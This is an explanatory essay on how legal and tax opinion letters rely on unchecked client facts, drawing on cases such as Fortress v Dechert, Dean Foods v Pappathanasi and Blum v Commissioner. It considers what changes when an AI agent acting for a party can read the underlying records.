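# Checking the facts assumed in a legal opinion when an AI agent has the records

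## How a legal opinion depends on facts its authors did not check

A legal opinion is a lawyer's written conclusion about how the law applies to stated facts, given to someone who intends to act on it. A bank may ask for one before making a loan, and a government may ask for one before using force. The opinion giver may be a single lawyer, a law firm or a government legal office. Opinion givers seldom witness the events they write about, so they take many of the facts from the client, and they often state in the opinion that they have not checked them.

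People who act on legal opinions have mostly accepted that the lawyers did not check the assumed facts, partly because the people relying on the opinions could not easily check them either. An AI agent may be better placed to do so. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as opening files, sending messages or making payments, on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. When a principal gives an agent an opinion to act on, the agent may already have access to records that would confirm or contradict the lawyers' assumptions.

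### The parts of an opinion

In this invented example, Brenlow Cold Storage wants to borrow $4 million from Ostrander Bank, which will not lend the money until it receives a letter from Brenlow's lawyers.

> To Ostrander Bank. We are counsel to Brenlow Cold Storage, Inc. (the Company) for its $4 million loan from you. *Documents reviewed.* We have read the loan agreement, the Company's charter and bylaws, the minutes of its board meeting of 3 March, and a certificate signed by its chief financial officer. *Representations.* We have relied on the certificate for matters of fact and have not investigated them ourselves. The officer states in it that the Company's existing debt is $5 million and that the Company will spend the loan on a new warehouse. *Assumptions.* We have assumed that all signatures are genuine and that all copies match their originals. *Conclusion.* On that basis, in our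 opinion, the Company has duly authorised the loan agreement, and borrowing under it does not breach the charter's $10 million limit on the Company's total debt. *Qualifications.* We express no opinion on tax or on the law of any other state. We give this opinion only as of its date, and only you may rely on it.

Lawyers call a letter like this a closing opinion because counsel for one side delivers it to the other when the deal closes. Here the lawyers conclude that Brenlow authorised the loan and that the loan fits under its debt limit. They could establish the authorisation from the bylaws and the minutes. They took the $10 million limit from the charter and the $4 million of new debt from the loan agreement, but the chief financial officer was their only source for the figure of $5 million in existing debt. Those figures put the total debt at $9 million, which is under the limit.

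A representation is a statement of fact by the client or another party that the opinion giver relies on. A factual assumption is a claim that the opinion takes as true without establishing it. The $5 million figure is both, because the officer stated it and the lawyers then assumed it was true.

The figure appears in an officer's certificate, a signed statement in which a senior person at the company vouches for particular facts so that the lawyers can use them. Willis (2025), writing for real estate lawyers, explains that the lawyers read the transaction documents, the client's organisational papers and documents from public authorities, and turn to certificates for facts that this reading cannot easily confirm. He says certificates are only for facts, never for points of law.

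Lawyers need certificates most when they write that a deal violates no charter, contract or law. Elza (2011), in *Duties, Obligations and Potential Liability for Signing Legal Opinion Letters*, cites the law professor Jonathan Lipson to explain why. A lawyer often knows firsthand how a board approved a deal, but to promise that the deal violates nothing, she might have to look into other transactions she has had no contact with. Elza also repeats a lawyers' maxim that opinions are only as good as the factual information behind them.

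### The customary rule and its limit

Customary practice is lawyers' shared understanding of what an opinion covers and what inquiry it requires. It governs a closing opinion even if the letter never mentions it. For American closing opinions, the main written source is the American Bar Association's *Statement of Opinion Practices* (2017). The *Statement* replaced a set of principles from 1998, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Obtaining National Consensus on Key Opinion Practices*, and the California Lawyers Association's *A Message from the Opinions Committee* dates its final publication to 2019.

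Under the Statement, lawyers preparing an opinion may rely on assumptions and on information from others, including the client, because they typically lack personal knowledge of all the facts they need. They may not rely on information they actually know to be false or unreliable. Information can be unreliable because it looks irregular on its face or because it comes from an inappropriate source, such as a forklift driver giving a figure for Brenlow's total debt. The lawyers need not question their colleagues or search their own firm's files unless they recognise that a particular colleague or record is reasonably likely to have information they need and lack.

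Firms that want to attach the rules to their letters can use a shorter version, the American Bar Association's *Core Opinion Principles* (2017). It repeats the provisions on reliance almost word for word, but omits the two limits that bar lawyers from resting an opinion on an unstated assumption they know to be incorrect and from giving an opinion they recognise will mislead the recipient. The drafters intended the short text to mean the same as the provisions it comes from, but a person or agent who sees only the attachment will not find either limit.

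The general law on lawyers sets a stricter standard than actual knowledge. Section 95 of the Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers, the American Law Institute's account of lawyers' duties, covers evaluations that a lawyer gives to someone other than the client. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.3* (2022) describes the bar's own rules on such evaluations as similar to section 95. Elza points to section 51 of the Restatement, under which a lawyer owes care to a third party once the client has invited that party to rely on the lawyer's evaluation. A lawyer can breach this duty without knowing that a fact is false.

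Sommer (1974), then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, observed in *The Attorney and Exemptions from Registration* that a sale of securities under one of the Commission's exemptions would usually involve an attorney's opinion that the exemption applied. The American Bar Association's ethics committee addressed such opinions the same year in Formal Opinion 335. It has the lawyer ask the client for the relevant facts and accept the answers unless they are incomplete, suspect, inconsistent or otherwise open to question. In that case, the lawyer must inquire further or decline to give the opinion. A similar rule has applied to tax practitioners. Under the federal regulations immediately before *Requirements for covered opinions* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, a practitioner could generally rely in good faith on the client's information without verifying it,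 but had to make reasonable inquiries if it appeared incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent with another important fact.

The duty to inquire is firmer when the client may be planning a crime or fraud. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) requires a lawyer to inquire when known facts create a high probability that the client wants the lawyer's services for criminal or fraudulent ends, and it counts a deliberate failure to inquire as knowledge. It does not require lawyers to scrutinise every client, and a lawyer may still believe an otherwise trustworthy client if some doubt remains after a reasonable inquiry. It also quotes a 1981 ethics opinion under which the lawyer must be satisfied on the facts "before him and readily available to him". An AI agent with access to the files may make more facts readily available.

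The American Bar Association amended its model rules in 2023 because some lawyers had unwittingly taken part in clients' crimes, as the ABA Journal's *Worried your legal work could contribute to clients' criminal conduct?* reports. The rules now require a lawyer to inquire into and assess the facts of each representation, and Joseph, Hollander & Craft's *ABA Formal Opinion 513* adds that this duty continues for as long as the representation does. The duty is meant to catch crime and fraud, so it does not cover a client's honest mistake about a debt figure.

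A law firm that says it did not check its client's facts may still be liable if it had good reason to know they were wrong. In *Kline v. First Western Government Securities, Inc.* (1994), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered three tax letters by a Chicago law firm. The firm argued that it could not be liable for misrepresentation because it had made clear that it was relying on the client's facts and had not investigated them. The court rejected the argument. It said that a firm that "knows or has good reason to know" that the client's description differs materially from the real transaction cannot escape liability by attributing the facts to someone else. The investors alleged that the firm had helped set up the client and design its trades, and on that evidence the court sent the claims to trial, without finding that the firm had known the description was inaccurate.

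The judges relied on a New Jersey case about a property that a tax letter valued at $5.3 million "as determined by the general partner". The investors in that case had evidence that the lawyer knew the property had been sold out of a bankruptcy for less than half that amount.

These authorities let an opinion giver rely on information from others unless the giver knows it is false or has reason to think that relying on it would be unreasonable. They differ over how much reason is enough. Business lawyers base the test on what the preparers actually know, while the Third Circuit would also hold a firm responsible for what it had good reason to know.

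### Five kinds of assumption

The rule treats some assumptions more leniently than others, and records can settle only some of them. The first three examples below come from the Brenlow letter, and the other two are assumptions that lawyers could have added.

| Kind of assumption | Example | What Brenlow's records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Genuineness of documents | The signatures on the loan agreement are genuine | Signing logs, or messages from the people who supposedly signed |
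| Client representation | Existing debt is $5 million | The figure itself, from the ledger and the older loan agreements |
| Prediction | Brenlow will spend the loan on a warehouse | Present plans only |
| Counterfactual assumption | Brenlow holds a storage licence, though both sides know that it has only applied for one | The pending application |
| Restated legal conclusion | The loan does not breach the charter | The facts behind the claim, but not the reading of the charter |

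Lawyers may assume that documents are genuine and that copies match originals without saying so in the opinion. Willis reproduces fifteen assumptions from a 2012 report on real estate loans, all of which by custom apply to an opinion even if the letter omits them. They include the assumptions that every signature is genuine and that there has been no fraud, duress or mutual mistake. A bank therefore has no assurance against forgery, even if the letter doesn't mention these assumptions.

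A reader can test whether a prediction was reasonable when the client made it, even though it is not yet true or false on the day of the letter. Willis's list also includes a prediction, that the parties' conduct "will continue to comply" with requirements of good faith and fair dealing. *Tax shelter opinions*, an earlier rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, required the practitioner to make sure that representations about future activities were clearly identified, reasonable and complete. If Brenlow's budget already commits the $4 million to paying off a supplier, that is a red flag, meaning information that would make a reasonable person doubt the assumption.

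A counterfactual assumption is one that the opinion giver or the client has reason to know is untrue. The American Bar Association's Statement permits such assumptions within limits. An assumption stated openly in the letter need not be correct or reliable, unless the lawyers recognise that it will cause the opinion to mislead the recipient. Ostrander may reasonably want to know whether the loan will be valid once the licence comes through, and a letter can answer that question by assuming the licence has been granted. But someone who finds the letter in a shared folder a year later, without the conversation that explained the assumption, may take it for a fact. Any other kind of assumption can also become counterfactual, because the definition depends on what people know. For example, an assumption that the signatures are genuine becomes counterfactual when the client knows of a forgery.

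Lawyers may not base an opinion on a representation that is "tantamount to the legal conclusion it expresses", in the Statement's phrase, although they may rely on a legal conclusion in an appropriate government official's certificate. If Brenlow's officer had certified that the loan did not breach the charter, and the lawyers had given that opinion because he said so, the bank would have paid the lawyers to repeat the officer's view. Real cases are less blatant. The letters in *Kline* were based on the client's representation that its customers would trade with a reasonable expectation of economic gain, and the Third Circuit observed that the firm's view of whether the transactions were valid depended on that point. The representation was partly factual, but it left the lawyers with rather little to decide.

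### What follows when an assumption is false

Every legal opinion has the form "if the assumed facts are true, the act is lawful". Lawyers sometimes state this condition explicitly. In the last of the *Kline* letters, dated November 1980, the firm declined to express any opinion on a transaction to the extent that the actual facts differed from those the client had described.

Suppose Brenlow's existing debt is really $5.5 million. The certificate is wrong, but adding the $4 million loan brings the total to $9.5 million, which is still within the limit. The loan would fit with any existing debt up to $6 million. A material assumption is one without which the conclusion no longer follows, so the material assumption here is that existing debt does not exceed $6 million. An agent that stopped at the first mismatch between the ledger and the certificate would flag an error that does not affect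 the legal conclusion.

Suppose the ledger shows $7 million of debt instead. The total is then $11 million, and the letter no longer supports the conclusion that the loan is within the limit. It still supports the finding that the board authorised the loan, which never depended on the debt figure. The higher total does not by itself show that the loan is unlawful, because the letter concluded only that the loan is lawful if the officer's figure is right. The limit in the charter might not count loans from shareholders, and if $2 million of the debt is loans of that kind, the total that counts is $9 million again. Brenlow's lawyers had no need to consider such a clause, because on the officer's figure the loan was within the limit either way. If the charter has no such clause, the loan does breach the limit, but the evidence for the breach is the charter and the ledger, not the letter.

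The same point can be put in probabilities. Let L be the proposition that the act is lawful. Then

P(L) = P(L | F) × P(F) + P(L | not F) × P(not F).

The lawyers' work bears only on P(L | F), the probability that the act is lawful if the facts are as stated. It does not make even that certain, because an opinion is a professional judgement and does not guarantee what a court will do. If a reader puts P(L | F) at 0.95 and thinks the facts are 80% likely to be as stated, then P(L | F) × P(F) is 0.76. P(L | not F) × P(not F) could be anything from 0 to 0.20, because the opinion does not address P(L | not F). The act is therefore between 76% and 96% likely to be lawful. If the reader checks and finds that F is true, the probability becomes 0.95. If F is false, it becomes P(L | not F), on which nobody has yet given advice.

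### Why lawyers do not check, and what an agent changes

The convention persists mainly because checking takes time and money. Under the American Bar Association's Statement, the benefit of an opinion to its recipient should warrant the time and expense of giving it. The association's ethics committee noted in Formal Opinion 491 that clients are generally entitled to be believed and that investigations can be costly and time-consuming. To confirm the $5 million, Brenlow's lawyers would have to collect every loan agreement the company has signed and reconcile them with its accounts, which is work they have no special skill in. Under the Statement, lawyers therefore generally do not confirm facts, and they may rely on others for matters such as valuation and the analysis of financial statements.

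The parties can also agree on who bears the risk that a fact is false. Ostrander can require Brenlow to promise in the loan agreement that Brenlow's debt is $5 million, and Ostrander will then have a claim if the promise is untrue. New York's highest court has recognised this kind of agreement. According to a ruling quoted by the Commercial Division Blog (2017), a party that has insisted on a written representation will often be justified in accepting it without making its own inquiry. If the bank would rather have the lawyers check the fact, it can ask them to, since the parties may vary customary practice by agreement. The usual assumptions also protect lawyers. Willis presents them as a way to reduce the risk that recipients will sue for negligent misrepresentation.

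*Does the Fortress Decision Offer Any Lessons for Opinion Givers?* (Powell, 2017) quotes a New York trial judge who objected to this, telling a law firm's counsel that "you're reducing an opinion letter to a worthless document". An appeals court sided with the firm, and Powell thinks that most if not all opinion practitioners would agree with the result. The judge overstated the point, because the legal analysis in a letter has value even when its facts need separate confirmation. But he was right that a reader learns less from the letter about whether the transaction is sound than the firm's name on it suggests.

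The first reason is much weaker when an agent has access to the records. Suppose that Brenlow's treasurer gives an AI agent the letter and tells it to draw down the $4 million. If the agent can read the ledger, it can add up the existing debt in seconds. Here the agent acts for the company that supplied the figure, which will be common because a client's own agent is the most likely to have the records. A client would find it hard to defend itself by citing an opinion based on its own mistaken certificate. The bank's agent would normally have no access to Brenlow's ledger, though it might have an old loan application with a different figure in it.

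The existing rules already give some weight to what a relying party could see. Under the Statement, the recipient of a closing opinion ordinarily need not verify it, but may not rely on it if the recipient knows that it is incorrect or if reliance is otherwise unreasonable in the circumstances. The Third Circuit used five factors to judge whether the investors' reliance was reasonable, including their opportunity to detect the fraud and their access to the relevant information. Both of these favoured the investors, because they had no way to check the facts behind the letters. They would probably count against a principal whose agent had access to the ledger, though this extrapolates from securities law and none of these cases involved an AI agent.

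Even when an agent can check the facts easily, the other reasons for assuming them remain. The parties' agreement about who bears the risk still applies, and a bank that holds a written promise about the debt may not want the question reopened. The ledger also doesn't settle the question by itself, because someone must decide whether a lease or a shareholder's loan counts as "debt" under the charter. An agent that gets this wrong could block a lawful loan. That would also be a problem for designers who favour law-following AI, the proposal that agents refuse illegal actions even when their principals ask for them.

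Customary practice is also a reason not to treat access to records as a duty to read them. A law firm need not search its own files unless its lawyers recognise that a particular record is reasonably likely to contain something they need. By that standard, an agent that can open all of Brenlow's records would not have to read them all before drawing down the loan. It would have to check the debt ledger, though, because the conclusion on the charter limit depends on one number recorded there.

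## Two business opinions: forged loan papers and an undisclosed grand jury

A swindler forged the signatures on papers for a loan that the supposed borrower knew nothing about. A law firm assumed in its opinion letter that the signatures were genuine, and the New York judge who heard the resulting lawsuit complained that the firm was making its letter worthless. The firm won on appeal. In an earlier Massachusetts case, a firm that had also declined to investigate its client's facts lost because its letter left out a criminal investigation in which its own lawyers had been defending the client.

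### A borrower that did not know of its own loan

Marc Dreier ran a New York law firm whose clients included the property developer Sheldon Solow. According to the Appellate Division, First Department, in *Fortress Credit Corp. v Dechert LLP* (2011), Dreier invited Fortress and other lenders in 2005 to lend to Solow's company, Solow Realty, with Dreier as guarantor. They made two loans totalling $60 million in 2006, and in 2008 Dreier proposed another $50 million loan. This time the lenders required an opinion from independent counsel that Solow Realty and Dreier had completed the formalities needed to make the loan binding on them.

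The law firm Dechert based its opinion on documents and information that Dreier supplied. Some of these documents had what looked like the signatures of Solow and his chief executive. The lenders wired the $50 million to a trust account at Dreier's own firm. Some months later the authorities arrested Dreier over another fraud, and the lenders discovered that Solow Realty had never been a party to any of the loans.

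Fortress sued Dechert. The trial judge let the case go ahead because he thought an opinion letter had to imply "some validity to the transaction", as Powell quotes him. The appeal judges unanimously dismissed the suit in November 2011. They heard no evidence and asked only whether the lenders could win if everything in their complaint were true.

The fraud claim failed because the lenders accused Dechert of recklessness, not of knowingly making a false statement. The malpractice claim failed because Dechert had never been the lenders' lawyer. The negligence claims also failed, although Dechert owed the lenders a duty of care because it had addressed the letter to them and, on their account, knew they would use it to decide whether to lend. The lenders did not claim that they had asked Dechert to do more than review specified documents, or to verify that the deal was legitimate. Without such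 a request, the judges said, the lenders could not show that Dechert had breached its duty.

The wording of the letter also protected the firm. The judges wrote that, under its terms, Dechert "assumed the genuineness of all signatures and the authenticity of the documents" and "undertook no independent investigation" of the facts. Dechert had therefore misrepresented nothing, and the lenders' own counsel had reviewed the letter before the lenders accepted it.

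The judges added that Dechert had no reason to suspect a forgery, since Dreier was Solow Realty's lawyer and was guaranteeing the loan. His role could also have been a reason for doubt, because he had a stake in the deal and all of Dechert's evidence that Solow Realty wanted the money came through him. But the lenders had already made two large loans through him, with international law firms advising them, and had suspected nothing either.

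Six months later the same court dismissed a nearly identical suit against a second firm, in *Fortress Credit Corp. v Ruskin Moscou Faltischek P.C.* (2012). Powell suggests that opinion givers add some sentences to their letters so that courts can dismiss such suits sooner. For example, a firm could disclose that another lawyer had engaged it and that it had had no direct contact with the borrower. This would also help the lender, because an agent reading the letter for the lender could see that nobody had confirmed the deal with the borrower.

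Lawyers who leave out reservations like Dechert's can face more legal risk. In *Lucky of 195 Madison St. Roofing & Contr. Inc. v Creif 109* (2023), impostors had taken out a $15 million mortgage in the name of a company they did not own. Their lawyer had written to the lender, without reservations, that he had reviewed original or certified documents and made such other "inquiries" as he thought necessary. The Appellate Division, First Department, let the lender's fraud claim against him proceed, holding that the allegations allowed a reasonable inference that he knew of the forgeries. It did not find that he actually knew.

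Willis cites a bar report that treats a general statement of this kind as unnecessary, because under customary practice an opinion giver is always taken to have reviewed whatever the opinion needs. The court still held the statement against the lawyer. Siporin (2023), in *A Case of Negligent Fraud*, objects that a lawyer who misjudges what inquiries are necessary is at most negligent. He also asks how much investigation would have been enough when the key documents were forgeries. The impostors had forged a filing that appeared on the Secretary of State's website, so an agent that checked the public register would have found the forged filing.

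### Checks that Dreier controlled

The evidence that the Fortress loan papers were forged was at Solow Realty, in its accounts and in what its executives knew. Dechert's files probably held nothing that contradicted the signatures, because the papers had come from Dreier. An agent that searched all of those files would have found consistent documents.

A phone call could have exposed the forgery, as long as the caller did not get the number from Dreier. *More brazen than Madoff?* (Parloff, 2009) describes how Dreier sold fake Solow notes to other funds. When fund managers asked to speak to Solow's company, Dreier gave them phone numbers answered by paid accomplices posing as its executives. In October 2008 he took representatives of one fund to Solow's real offices, where an accomplice posed as the company's controller. The real chief executive walked past the glass wall of the conference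 room, recognised Dreier and did not interrupt. A fund could have recorded the calls or the meeting as confirmation that the notes were real.

An officer at another prospective buyer then cold-called Solow's outside auditor, whose name Dreier had forged on the financial statements. The SEC (2008), the US securities regulator, alleged in its complaint that the audit partner recognised the forgery immediately on seeing the letter. A fund that had already paid $13.5 million demanded its money back and got it. These sales came after the Fortress loan but involved the same supposed borrower. One call to Solow Realty, on a number that the lenders or Dechert had looked up independently, would very probably have exposed the $50 million loan too. According to the ABA Journal's *Appeals Court Nixes Investor Suit Over Dechert Opinion Letter*, Dreier's whole fraud came to $400 million.

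The lenders' own bank records might also have helped. Parloff reports that Dreier had to pay the interest on the fake notes himself. A lender's AI agent could look up which account earlier interest payments came from. Payments from Dreier's firm would be a warning sign, though not proof of fraud, because a borrower's lawyer may forward a client's payments.

### The creamery's lawyers

In October 1997 a federal grand jury, a panel that hears prosecutors' evidence and decides whether to bring charges, subpoenaed records from West Lynn Creamery, a Massachusetts dairy company. The jury was investigating the creamery's payments to Michael and Cathy Gavriel, who ran Dunkin' Donuts shops. The creamery's law firm, Rubin and Rudman, opened a matter called "Criminal-Rebate Investigation". The judge in *Dean Foods Co. v. Pappathanasi* (2004) described what happened next in detail.

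The partner in charge, Michael Altman, interviewed the creamery's staff and had a colleague spend about seven hours researching tax evasion and conspiracy. He also spoke twice to James Merberg, the Gavriels' defence lawyer, who thought the creamery and his own clients had both committed crimes. After early December Altman heard nothing more from the prosecutor, and stopped work on the matter.

In June 1998 the creamery's owners sold it to Garelick Farms, a subsidiary of Suiza Foods. Rubin and Rudman wrote to Garelick that, to the firm's knowledge, nobody had brought or threatened any lawsuit or investigation against the creamery except those listed in a schedule. The grand jury investigation was not on the schedule. The lawyers wrote that they had relied on the sellers' statements and had "made no independent investigation" of them. They added that "nothing has come to our attention which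 causes us to doubt the accuracy thereof." A clause of this kind appears twice in the letter.

Four partners had a part in the sale, and each knew something different:

| Partner | Part in the sale | Knowledge of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Altman | Answered questions about the subpoena, unaware that the firm was writing an opinion | Everything in the file, including Merberg's accusations and a second subpoena, to the credit union that had lent to the Gavriels |
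| Gene Barton | Ran the sale and prepared the letter | The subpoena, and Altman's "guesstimate" that the matter had probably gone away |
| Charles Speleotis | Had brought in the client, and joined the meeting about the schedule | The subpoena, and the fact that Merberg was trying to blame the creamery |
| Jason Sokolov | Helped draft the letter, added the "nothing has come to our attention" wording and approved the letter for the firm | None |

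Barton and Speleotis had advised the seller, Arthur Pappathanasi, to put the subpoena on the schedule. He refused because he feared that relatives who often opposed him would use it to interfere with the sale. Sokolov ordinarily asked the client's litigators whether they had anything to raise, but this time he did not.

In September 1998 the prosecutor told Altman that the creamery was a target. The creamery agreed in 2001 to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States and paid a $7.2 million fine. Garelick's president said at the trial that he would not have bought the company if he had known of the investigation.

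The judge found Rubin and Rudman liable for negligence and for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who justifiably relies on it in business. He measured the firm's care against customary practice, using a 1998 report that both sides accepted. The report was by TriBar, a committee of bar association representatives. TriBar, like the American Bar Association in its later Statement, expected lawyers to consult a colleague they knew had important information.

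Barton had consulted Altman, but had asked only whether the investigation seemed to be over. The judge saw "a dramatic difference" between that question and asking whether the firm could leave the grand jury out of a letter containing such a clause. The judge would not let Barton rely on a guess from a colleague who did not know it would be used for an opinion. One of the buyers' experts said that Barton should have either disclosed the facts or declined to give the opinion. Saying that it had not investigated did not protect the firm, because it also made a false claim about what it knew.

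The judge awarded damages of $7,200,400, which covered the fine and a $400 special assessment. He also awarded the reasonable legal costs the buyers had incurred after the closing, but left the amount to be decided later. The buyers put their total costs in the criminal case at about $2.17 million. The judge held the firm liable but none of its partners individually, and he rejected a claim under the state's unfair-practices law.

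Altman's memoranda were in the firm's files, and Barton could probably have read them in an hour or two. They would have given him ample reason to doubt the schedule, but they stopped in December 1997 and could not show that the investigation was still open. The proof was in Michael Gavriel's plea agreement of March 1998, in which he promised to cooperate with an ongoing investigation. Merberg, his lawyer, would have known of it. The judge noted that Altman or Barton needed only to telephone Merberg, whose number was in one of Altman's memoranda. The judge may have been optimistic, since Merberg had been hostile and expected his clients' interests to diverge from the creamery's. But even a refusal to talk should have made them doubt Altman's guess.

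In FindLaw's *Liability for Attorneys’ Opinion Letters*, two Goulston & Storrs lawyers criticised the judge's reference to a law firm's "collective knowledge". They feared that a letter about litigation would come to cover what every lawyer at a firm knows, when the TriBar committee had limited it to what the lawyers preparing the opinion know. The worry is reasonable, but the result did not depend on the broader reading, because Barton knew about the subpoena and who had handled it. The ruling is also only a trial court's, and earlier in 2004 another judge of the same court had held, in a case against the firm Hale and Dorr, that a borrower's lawyers owed no duty of care to the banks that received a similar letter.

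### What the clause would mean for an agent

Suppose Barton had prepared the letter with an AI agent that could search every file at the firm. A search for the creamery's name would have found the criminal matter in seconds. It is less clear what "nothing has come to our attention" would mean in such a letter.

Read broadly, the clause treats everything the agent could find as having come to its attention, so it guarantees that no file at the firm contradicts the letter. A narrow reading covers only what the agent has read during its work and what it would have learned by following up the red flags it met. This matches what the TriBar committee expected of lawyers. Under the narrow reading, an agent that knew of the subpoena would still have had to open Altman's file, where it would have found the creamery's investigation.

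One argument for keeping the narrow reading, even when searching takes almost no effort, is that the buyer needs to know what the opinion means. Garelick was entitled to the assurance that lawyers customarily give with those words. If easier searching widened their meaning, the same sentence from two firms would mean different things depending on their software, and the buyer could not tell which meaning applied.

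The custom had other reasons besides cost. FindLaw quotes the TriBar committee as saying that a search of the files or a broad inquiry around the firm is unlikely to reveal "anything of value". The creamery's file, like Brenlow's ledger, would also have needed interpreting. It held both Merberg's accusations and Altman's notes that Merberg had a "skewed version" of events, so the agent or a lawyer would have had to decide whom to believe. A search of every file would also reach other clients' secrets. If the agent learned from another client's file that the creamery was in trouble, the firm might be unable to sign the letter or to explain why.

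The other side has a fair point, because the committee also relied on the volume of a firm's files and the number of lawyers involved, and an agent makes both much less of an obstacle. That is a reason for lawyers to revise the custom openly, but it does not justify reading a wider promise into letters whose senders and recipients understood the narrower one. In the meantime, a lawyer who knows that a colleague has a file on the client's criminal investigation can hardly plead lack of time when an agent could summarise it in a minute.

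A firm could not safely avoid the problem by keeping information from its agents. An agent that had done the research for Altman and could still consult its notes would have access to much of what Altman knew. If the firm gave the sale to a separate agent without those notes, that agent would be as uninformed as Sokolov, whose ignorance did not protect Rubin and Rudman.

The agent should also describe its search accurately in the letter. The FindLaw article advises opinion givers to specify whom they spoke to and which files they checked. Hale and Dorr had defined its knowledge as the "conscious awareness" of the lawyers who had given the borrower substantive attention, but it also listed 27 items it had examined. The judge held that this list and the words "to our knowledge" implied that the firm had superior knowledge, and he let a misrepresentation claim proceed. An agent that searched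 only the sale file should therefore say so, and a buyer like Garelick could then ask about the other files.

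## Tax shelter opinions based on the taxpayer's own statements

The lenders in the Fortress case and the buyer of the creamery relied on letters whose facts came from other people, but a taxpayer who relies on a tax opinion when he files his return has usually supplied many of the facts himself. Under US tax law, the opinion therefore does not protect him from a penalty if he knew or had reason to know that a statement behind it was untrue, even if the adviser reasoned correctly from the facts given.

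### What a taxpayer buys

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can charge a penalty for underpaying tax, usually 20% of the underpayment. The rate rises to 40% for a gross valuation misstatement, such as reporting that an asset cost at least four times what it really did.

A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing that he had reasonable cause for the underpayment and acted in good faith. Taxpayers commonly do this by showing that they relied on the advice of a competent and independent professional. If a court rejects that advice, the taxpayer owes the tax but not the penalty. In *American Boat Company, LLC v. United States of America* (2009), a case in another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, the penalty at stake was 40% of $1,260,544, or about $504,000.

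Under Treasury Regulation 1.6664-4 (*26 CFR § 1.6664–4*, 2014), relying on a professional "does not necessarily demonstrate reasonable cause and good faith". Paragraph (c)(1) sets two minimum conditions. The adviser must have considered all the relevant facts, so the taxpayer may not hold any back. The advice also must not rest on unreasonable assumptions, which include any representation that the taxpayer knows, or has reason to know, is unlikely to be true, such as an inaccurate statement of his purpose in entering a transaction. The Treasury made clear in its notice in the Federal Register (1995) that unreasonable assumptions about future events count too.

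*Framework for the Reasonable Cause and Good Faith Defense* (2026) summarises a three-part test that courts often apply, from the US Tax Court's decision in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000). The adviser must have been a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance. The taxpayer must have given the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and must actually have relied in good faith on the adviser's judgement. The Seventh Circuit adds that a taxpayer cannot reasonably rely on an adviser if he knew or should have known about the adviser's inherent conflict of interest.

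Advisers have a separate duty under 31 CFR 10.37, part of the Treasury's rules for lawyers, accountants and others who practise before the IRS. An adviser who gives written tax advice must make reasonable efforts to find out the relevant facts, and may not rely on a client's statement if the adviser knows or reasonably should know that it is unsound. Because this duty depends on the adviser's knowledge, an adviser can comply with it while the client, who knows more, loses his protection.

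### The letter Scott Blum signed

In 1998 Scott Blum, the founder of the online retailer Buy.com, sold $45 million of its shares, all of which counted as profit for tax purposes. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Blum v. Comm'r* (2012), KPMG, the accounting firm that prepared his tax returns, offered him a scheme called the Offshore Portfolio Investment Strategy (OPIS) for a minimum fee of $687,500. He agreed after two one-hour meetings, without seeing a written prospectus.

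The scheme depended on basis, which is roughly the amount that tax law treats an owner as having paid for an asset. A higher basis produces a larger loss when the owner sells. OPIS gave Blum a high basis in four steps:

1. In October 1998 a trust that Blum controlled bought 10,469 shares in the Swiss bank UBS for about $2.25 million.
2. A Cayman Islands partnership created for the scheme agreed to buy 163,980 UBS shares for $45 million. It paid none of the price at the time, and its other agreements with UBS ensured that it would never keep the shares.
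3. On 27 November UBS took the shares back. On KPMG's theory, the partnership's $45 million basis then passed to the trust's own UBS shares and options.
4. In December the trust sold its 10,469 shares for $3.26 million and reported a basis of $39.7 million.

The trust had made about $1 million on those shares, before fees, because UBS stock had risen. Blum reported a loss of more than $36 million on them, and nearly $9 million more on options that had cost $675,000. These losses cancelled his gain from Buy.com. His actual loss on the scheme was about $1.5 million.

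Under the economic substance doctrine, courts may disregard a transaction that has no real purpose or effect beyond saving tax. An opinion that OPIS worked therefore had to assume that Blum had a reasonable prospect of profit before tax. KPMG had told him so in its engagement letter, and had recommended that he get independent advice on the investment.

Blum filed his 1998 return on 15 April 1999. KPMG then sent him a representation letter it had written, and he signed it in May. The letter stated that he had independently reviewed the economics of the strategy and believed it had a reasonable opportunity to earn a reasonable pre-tax profit. After that, KPMG issued a 99-page opinion, dated as of December 1998, that the tax treatment would "more likely than not" stand.

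The statement about the review was untrue. Blum had not analysed the scheme or asked his investment advisers to do so. The Tax Court found that he knew the statement was untrue, or would have known if he had read the letter. The statement about his belief is harder to test, and the court judged it by his conduct. He knew almost nothing about the other parties, did not follow the investment, and had hired KPMG as a tax adviser. His own expert witness put the chance of losing money at 76.3%.

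In a 2005 agreement with prosecutors, under which it paid $456 million, KPMG admitted that some of its tax partners had issued opinions that they knew relied on false facts. That admission covered its shelter business generally. As for Blum's own letter, the Tenth Circuit appeals court thought in *Blum v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2013) that KPMG probably knew the statement was false.

Blum argued in his defence that KPMG would have issued its opinion whatever he signed, so the advice was not "based upon" his statement. The judges called the argument clever but rightly rejected it. The legal conclusion required a taxpayer with a non-tax reason for the deal, and Blum had attested that he had one. The conclusion depended on that statement whether or not anyone at KPMG believed it.

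The court upheld a negligence penalty on three grounds and said any one would have been enough. KPMG was promoting the scheme, so its advice was not independent. Blum had signed a false statement. He had also filed his return before he received the opinion he claimed to have relied on. An AI agent preparing that return could have found the first and third problems by reading the engagement letter, which set out KPMG's fee and role, and noticing that there was no opinion on file. The representation letter came later, but an agent asked to get it signed could have searched Blum's email for any review of the investment. Finding none would not prove that he had never done one, but the agent could have asked him.

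The same rule applies although KPMG is an accounting firm, because the penalty depends on whether the taxpayer relied on professional tax advice. The Seventh Circuit quotes a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Boyle*, that allows a taxpayer to rely on "an accountant or attorney" for advice on a matter of tax law. KPMG's letter gave that kind of advice, reaching five conclusions on points such as whether the money UBS paid for the shares would count as a dividend. Its factual assumptions therefore need the same attention from an agent as those in a law firm's opinion.

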